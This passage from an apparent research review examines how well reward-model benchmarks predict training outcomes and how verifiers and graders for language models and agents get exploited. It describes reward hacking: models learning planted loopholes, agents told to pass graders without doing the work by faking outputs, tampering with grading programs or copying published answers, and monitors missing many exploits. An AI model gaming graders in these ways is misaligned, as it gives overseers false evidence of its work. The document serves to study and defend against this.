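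The benchmark has 16,038 human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, plus sets of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored them, and the answer it scored highest became the "chosen" answer in a pair, with one of the others as the "rejected" answer. Frick and colleagues then trained nine copies of the Llama model, one on each reward model's pairs, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

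The trained models received ratings from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama model. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the largest in the test, which had 340 billion parameters.

The best predictor of these ratings was accuracy, meaning how often the reward model agreed with individual human votes. Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank 20 chatbots by its average verdicts and compared that ranking with the human one. The correlation between the two rankings predicted almost nothing about training, probably because errors on individual pairs average out in a ranking of chatbots, while DPO learns from each pair, including those the reward model got wrong.

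A reward model's score in its weakest category often predicted results better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because the language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings of these nine models.

The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Frick and colleagues report 0.77 overall, but with nine models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlation would be partly due to luck. DPO also uses answers that the reward model scored before training began, so it can't reinforce new answers that the reward model overrates, as reinforcement learning can.

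### Lineage can matter more than the score

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. The last two columns show average scores on overlapping but different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other. Before training, the model scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

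| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the trained model, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

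The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but training with them improved the language model by at most 2.3 points. Training with the nine in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Within that group, the benchmark score made no visible difference, since a reward model that scored 49.8 improved the language model as much as one that scored 68.7.

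The difference in lineage is fairly small here. These three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 8B SFT but went through different later training.

The overall correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results depends on which reward models are in the sample. Across all 17, it is about 0.72 for RewardBench 2 and 0.85 for RM-Bench. Without the three that were trained on flipped preferences, it is about −0.72 for both benchmarks. The correlations turn negative because the highest-scoring reward models in this sample happen to have a different lineage, not because accuracy does harm.

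Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model and use them to train a reward model from the same lineage as their own model. Their evidence comes from one language model and five mismatched reward models. They also report the best checkpoint from each run, so a run that improved and then collapsed would still look successful.

### Similar scores, opposite results

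*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) reports a larger contrast between two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a general model, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, each to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge also kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

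The judges' accuracy on three benchmarks did not predict this. Lai and colleagues then measured how often judges gave a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, which they call spurious correctness.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
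| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one illustration, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation, and a judge compares a sympathetic answer with a worse, clinical one. The judge picks the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. The verdict is correct, but a model trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points.

To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair, given the correct label or, for HelpSteer3, the comments of human annotators. It then checks whether the judge's explanation identifies the same decisive difference. The proposed measure, the fidelity score, is the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation are right:

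fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3 this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B, a wide gap between judges with almost equal accuracy.

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, fidelity scores had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained models' performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B. Across the six other training runs the paper lists, the correlations are about 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. With six runs, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

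Fidelity failed to predict the training result in one pair of runs. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts without checking its explanations, its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the model trained with this judge averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 with the original judge. When they rewarded the judge only if its explanation was also right, fidelity rose to 54.0% and the trained model averaged 61.7.

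The fidelity score also depends on which reasons Gemini 3 Pro identifies as decisive in each comparison, so a judge that gives a different but valid reason loses credit. Gemini 3 Pro itself has the best fidelity scores of the models tested on two of the three benchmarks. Shared lineage could also explain the original contrast, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the model it trained. The experiment is still a clear case of accuracy failing to predict a collapse, but it is weaker evidence that bad explanations caused the collapse.

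### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks the answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between the scores. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. If the likely answers all have nearly the same score, these changes are tiny, even if the order is perfect.

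The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, weighted by how likely the language model is to give each answer. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

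Suppose a language model has three possible answers to a question, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fair | 30% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reward model A orders all three pairs correctly. B scores the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%. But A's reward variance is only 0.000045, while B's is about 0.080.

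The average true quality before training is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.25. Take the simplest kind of language model, with one adjustable number (a logit) per answer that sets its probability. One training step of size 1 adds to each number

probability × (score − average score)

With A, the average score is 0.505, so the good answer's number rises by 0.10 × 0.015 = 0.0015. With B, the average is 0.16 and the rise is 0.10 × 0.84 = 0.084. After this step, the average quality is 0.2507 with A and 0.2586 with B. B, the less accurate reward model, has produced about 13 times as much improvement. Training with either model would eventually lead to the good answer, but developers stop training long before that point.

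For selection, the advantage is reversed. If the language model gives two answers and the reward model keeps one, A always keeps the better one, and the average quality is 0.415. B picks the poor answer whenever the choice is between poor and fair, so its average is 0.235, which is worse than the 0.25 without selection. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because the answer it scores highest is always the best one available. A reward model that is merely more accurate than chance has no such guarantee, as B shows.

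Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, so the low variance in their experiments isn't just due to the units.

The main experiment compared six reward models for training the language model Pythia-2.8B, using the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality. One of the six was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged, which made it perfectly accurate. Quality rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of the squeezed model, which was designed to be accurate and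 slow.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise accordingly. Accurate reward models also have an advantage in long training. True quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models than with the true scores, and it could fall if training continued. The proofs that compare reward models use a simplified language model like the one in the example, but the experiments used ordinary language models.

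Razin and colleagues also show that the best reward model depends on the language model, since the same scores can separate one model's likely answers well and another's badly. This could explain the lineage effect. Malik and colleagues' reward models from a different lineage barely changed the language model in training, as would happen if their scores for its answers had low variance. But this could also happen if those reward models were inaccurate on the language model's own answers.

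That second problem is easy to miss with a standard benchmark, because its answers come from models other than the one being trained. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on other models' answers. It ordered 76% of pairs from those models correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by Pythia. Another reward model, trained only on Pythia's answers, ordered 63% of the other models' pairs correctly and 66% of Pythia's. A standard benchmark would favour the first, but the second was more accurate on Pythia's answers, which are the ones that matter for training, and had twice the variance.

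### What accuracy benchmarks are still good for

The best argument for accuracy benchmarks is that they take little time and effort to run. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to test an average 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2. Testing the same reward model in training requires using it to train a language model, evaluating that language model, and perhaps collecting thousands of human votes.

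The benchmarks also help predict results in selection, and they can rule out bad reward models for any purpose. All three reward models trained on flipped preferences had low benchmark scores, and training with the worst of them reduced the model's performance from 54.1 to 38.0. Razin and colleagues add that more accurate reward models are usually less susceptible to reward hacking, where the reward rises without the intended improvement. It therefore makes sense to reject reward models with low scores and to test those with high scores further, using answers from the model they will select from or train.

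A judge can do well overall and still be weak in one domain. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a small local judge on 485 RewardBench 2 items. It passed their overall thresholds with both prompts they tried, but with the stricter prompt it picked the right answer on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions.

### Personalised answers and agent trajectories

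Ma and colleagues checked whether their benchmark for personalised answers predicts results in selection and training. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score, by the quality of the answers each selected from 16 samples, and by the quality of the answers from a small model trained with each. Another language model graded the answers against the user's stated wishes.

Scores on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results in selection and 0.37 with results in training. Two rival personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The evidence is far too weak to support their description of the benchmark as a faithful predictor. With only six reward models, a random ranking would match or beat 0.26 about one time in three and 0.37 about one time in four. The narrow confidence intervals they report for each model's accuracy reflect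 the number of test pairs and don't reduce the uncertainty from ranking only six models. The benchmark does better on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, and these measures also favour it over its rivals.

For agent trajectories, Sun and colleagues tested their OS-Shepherd reward models on runs from OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena. The models were the best open judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, measured by agreement with each benchmark's own graders. This is evidence that OS-Shepherd can judge unfamiliar tasks, but the paper's main results don't test whether an agent improves when OS-Shepherd selects its runs or supplies its reward. Sun and colleagues call 90% accuracy a common working threshold for a reward model used in training, but their main experiments don't test that threshold. The results for written answers give reason to doubt that any single accuracy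 figure could serve as a threshold.

Even for selection, the better judge can depend on the number of runs. Most trajectory judges only accept or reject, so a developer who wants one run has to pick at random among the accepted ones, or among all of them if the judge accepts none. Take two judges from OSReward. Qwen3.5-397B accepts 95.2% of successes and 21.4% of failures. GPT-5.2 accepts 73.0% and 7.8%, and has lower accuracy and lower balanced accuracy. Suppose an agent succeeds on 43% of its attempts, every task is equally hard, and the judges' errors are independent. The chosen run would then succeed this often:

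| Runs per task | Perfect judge | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 68% | 61% | 59% |
| 4 | 89% | 74% | 76% |
| 8 | 99% | 77% | 86% |

With two runs, Qwen's higher rate of accepting successes gives it a small lead. With eight, GPT-5.2 nearly always accepts at least one success, and its lower rate of accepting failures matters more. The success rate can't exceed the judge's precision no matter how many runs the agent makes, and at this base rate that precision is 77% for Qwen and 88% for GPT-5.2. Real results would probably be worse, because a judge that misjudges one run of a task is likely to misjudge others.

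Researchers could use existing data to test whether a judge's benchmark score predicts how well it selects among runs. AJ-Bench contains several labeled runs, both successful and failed, of the same data-system tasks. Each judge could choose one run per task, and researchers could compare the share of its choices that succeeded with its benchmark score. The equivalent test for training would require training a separate agent with each judge and having people or reliable scripts grade the results.

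## Tests of whether a verifier holds up when it is optimised against

A labelled set shows how often a verifier errs on existing runs, but training changes the runs. The agent produces many variants, and training makes whatever the verifier accepts more common, including failures it accepts by mistake. An error that affects one labelled run in a hundred can end up affecting most of the runs produced in training. Accuracy on a fixed set does little to predict this. Two judges in *R-Align*, for example, had nearly equal accuracy but led to opposite training results.

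### Random errors and blind spots

Suppose two judges each accept 90% of successful runs. Judge A also accepts 20% of failed runs, at random. Judge B accepts every failed run that ends with a particular kind of convincing report and rejects all other failures. If 2% of the agent's failures end with such a report, B's false positive rate is 2%, a tenth of A's. A labelled set of 60 failures would contain no such report about 30% of the time, and B would then seem to accept no failures.

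With A, a failed run earns the same average reward whatever it looks like, so the agent can raise its reward only by succeeding more often. With B, a failed run that contains the report always earns the reward, which is more than a successful run earns on average. The table shows how each judge would grade an agent that gradually learns to exploit B.

| Agent's runs | True success rate | A: false positive rate | A: runs accepted | B: false positive rate | B: runs accepted |
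|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 48% | 2% | 37% |
| Half of the failures contain the report | 40% | 20% | 48% | 50% | 66% |
| Every run is a failure with the report | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

*Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies published in October 2026, finds a similar contrast in real training. It defines an error as random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. Random errors mostly slow learning, because they shrink the training signal in proportion to Youden's J. In one of the studies, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 76% with correct rewards. But another model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

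If a model can learn to trigger false positives, they can stop improvement early or destroy the ability that the training was meant to build. Systematic false negatives usually do less harm, because a model can often learn to avoid them. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The synthesis found no training studies of verifiers for long agent tasks.

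### Planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a verifier that was always right and added one error at a time. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, so they could follow true accuracy throughout. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved after training.

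| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains planted word 1 | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains planted word 2 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two planted words had such different effects because each appeared in a different style of answer. The first appeared in ordinary worked solutions, which were mostly correct. The second appeared in answers where the model made up its final result, so rewarding the word also rewarded guessing.

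Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, which is how far the true reward of answers containing a pattern is above or below their group's average. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. A model already trained to follow instructions never wrote the second word, and its training went almost as well as with the perfect verifier.

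When the second word earned a false acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. *Checking the Checkers* attributes this to a low conditional advantage, which can't fully explain it because conditional advantage depends on the true reward, not on how often the error occurs. A more likely reason is that a correct answer always earned the reward, so once the model could solve more than half of the problems, solving them earned more than guessing with the word. This fits the result when the word worked 80% of the time, where one model's accuracy first fell and then recovered. This explanation also implies that an error that occurs half the time may still do harm on problems the model can rarely solve.

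A verifier with a lower false positive rate can even produce a worse model. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted wrong answers to one side of the correct value, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse. The one-sided error probably pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Models may learn to exploit a verifier's errors especially easily when the same error works on many tasks. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), exploitation increased with the number of prompts on which the same error worked. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which suggests that a model applies what it learns on one prompt to others.

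### Predicting which loophole a model will find

A planted error is known in advance, whereas a real judge may have many loopholes, and a developer needs to know which ones matter for a particular model. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict this before training. They reasoned that training can reinforce a loophole only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Their predictor, exposure, multiplies the two rates:

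exposure = answers per training step × share that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Each training step had 256 answers. If a model uses a pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.1 rewarded answers per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. An audit based only on the judge's acceptance rates would rank the second pattern as the bigger risk.

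Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known kinds of worthless answer that can fool judges of mathematics. They gave each judge worthless answers to 471 problems and measured how often it accepted each kind. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to measure how often it produced each kind. The model almost never did so by itself, so they added worthless answers to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. They then trained it in 36 main runs, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward in each run. A hidden checker recorded which answers were correct.

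| Test | Runs with exploitation | First loophole named by exposure | Named by the judge's acceptance rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One loophole blocked in advance | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two patterns added, in small amounts | 6 | 6 | 2 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the model would exploit it. A fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original it was tuned from (97.9% to 93.3%), but on hard problems the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

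Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When most answers to a problem fail, a worthless answer that the judge accepts scores far above its group's average, so training reinforces it strongly. Each such answer to a hard problem had about 2.6 times the effect of one to an easy problem.

The missed prediction came from a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the model's answers overall, so using the pattern gave almost no advantage over answering normally. A refined score that subtracts this overall rate also identified the first loophole in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs.

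More seriously, exposure predicts only the first loophole. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later took over, although its exposure before training had been below the level at which any pattern took off in the main runs. Blocking the predicted loophole didn't prevent exploitation either. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the model had exploited before, it began exploiting another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run. The method also can't rank a loophole that nobody has listed. The test covers only one small model and short answers to mathematics problems, so it is unknown whether the method works for agents, which can combine many actions into an exploit.

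### Attacking graders on purpose

For agent tasks, researchers have mostly looked for loopholes by telling capable models to find them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) reports an audit in which three models attempted 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. In these tasks, an agent works on a computer by typing commands. The models were told to pass the grader without doing the work, but weren't shown the grader's code. A model judge then separated exploits from honest solutions. The models found exploits for 409 tasks (22%). People checked the first 49 of these and found no mistakes.

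*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, gives a lower count from what appears to be the same audit. The team attacked the 395 most promising tasks again and confirmed that 331 were exploitable, or 18% of the total. The difference is much larger for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the two papers count 47 and 14 of the 89 tasks as exploitable. Both papers' figures depend on what counts as an exploit and on how hard the attackers tried, so neither is a firm estimate of how many graders are weak.

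In about 60% of the confirmed exploits, the agent submitted something that passed every test but did no real work. In the others, it produced the expected output without computing it, or interfered with the programs the grader relied on.

Unearned passes were much rarer in ordinary runs on most of the benchmarks that Luo and colleagues examined. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) likewise found a problem with only 4 of 142 passes by existing entries on Terminal-Bench 2. But the higher figures are more relevant to training, which rewards an agent for repeating any exploit it finds.

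### Repairing graders without rejecting honest work

A grader that rejected every run would be impossible to exploit, so a test of a repaired grader has to include honest work. Zeng and colleagues first moved each grader to a separate environment, where it receives only the files that the agent is supposed to submit. One model then attacked the grader with full sight of its code, and another repaired whatever the first had exploited. They kept a repair only if it passed three checks:

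1. A reviewer found that it had not removed an important test or changed what the task required.
2. Every stored honest solution still passed.
3. A new agent, given only the original instructions, could still solve the task.

The third check matters because stored solutions cover only some of the valid approaches. One repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but blocked a file that a new honest solution needed. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports a similar problem in an earlier system, which checked repairs only against the reference solution and so accepted one that disabled a legitimate programming tool.

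Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and tested them against stronger models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 terminal tasks, as shares of all attempts.

| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed: no help | With hints about known exploits | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
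| Repaired, with all three checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Repaired, without the checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

The repairs worked well against attackers who couldn't see the code, but an attacker who could see it still succeeded in most attempts. Leaving out the checks made the graders slightly harder to exploit but also eliminated a fifth of the honest passes.

The repairs lowered pass rates on honest attempts more on another collection of 155 automatically generated tasks, where the rates of three models fell by 4 to 8 points. Nobody checked whether these attempts had solved the task, so some of the lost passes may have been incomplete work that the original graders wrongly accepted. An audit of a hardened grader should therefore have people label a sample of the honest attempts that the grader rejects.

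### Spotting exploits in trajectories

Another defence is to have a model read each trajectory and flag exploits of the grader. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model the task, the trajectory and the official result. The model was right only 36.4% of the time, while a coin flip would average 50%. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the other runs. The paper describes a sample of 40 trajectories, but these two rates require a larger one, such as 40 exploits and 40 other runs.

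A trajectory often doesn't show whether an exploit affected the score. An agent may tamper with a file the grader never reads, or abandon an exploit and then solve the task honestly. In one task, an agent downloaded the published answers and put them in the required format. The file was correct in every way the grader could check, and an honest run got the same score.

Zheng and colleagues therefore recorded evidence outside the agent's control:

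- which files and websites the agent opened
- what it handed to the grader
- which inputs the grader used
- where the final score came from

A separate set of model auditors examined the submitted work and other evidence that needed interpretation. With this evidence, the system was right in 121 of the 126 runs on which it gave a verdict, or 96%. It abstained on another 18 runs and identified 50 of the 60 exploits. The extra evidence accounts for only part of the rise from 36% to 96%, because the two tests used different runs and the second system could abstain.

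Bercovich and colleagues had much better results from trajectories alone. They had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked, and set the threshold to flag 5% of honest runs. GPT-5.4 caught 82% of exploits when it could read the agent's comments and reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the actions and their results. Even at the higher rate, more than half of the flagged runs would be honest if 5% of passing runs in ordinary use were exploits.

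The exploits in this test were probably easier to spot because the agents had instructions to cheat and often discussed it openly. An agent that finds an exploit during ordinary training may not describe it as cheating. Comparing several attempts at the same task may help reveal exploits. *Checking the Checkers* reports that showing a model ten trajectories together raised its score for detecting artificial exploits from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect.

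### What a stress test adds to a labelled set

An attack searches for errors that a labelled set is unlikely to contain, and an exposure audit can then show which of those errors a particular model is likely to reach first. An attack can't replace a labelled set, though, because its runs are too unusual to estimate the verifier's ordinary error rate.

Neither method can show that no loopholes remain. After the repairs by Zeng and colleagues, 68% of the 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 had originally exploited survived three new attacks. But if an agent hits a loophole once in 100 attempts, three attacks would miss it 97% of the time. The same loophole would come up about 770 times in a training run of 76,800 attempts, the size of those run by Lyu and colleagues. In their main runs, patterns began to spread rapidly after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

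Developers therefore also need to check the verifier during training, on the agent's current runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check for a coding model. The developers graded each submission in a separate environment, had another model inspect the ones that passed, and gave no reward to those it identified as exploits.

When developers can't thoroughly check every attempt, they can focus on groups of attempts in which few pass. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) found that checking these groups first stopped exploitation on programming problems with half as many checks, but only when a caught exploit earned a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If every passing attempt in a group is an exploit and the developer reduces its reward to that of a failure, all the attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Giving exploits a lower reward than failures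 makes the model less likely to repeat them.

Even a perfect verifier may not remove the habit if developers use it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth training step, which prevented most of the damage from milder errors but not the collapse. Using it at every second step prevented the collapse, but the model usually kept producing the planted pattern alongside correct work. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested whether training with their repaired graders produces agents that exploit less.
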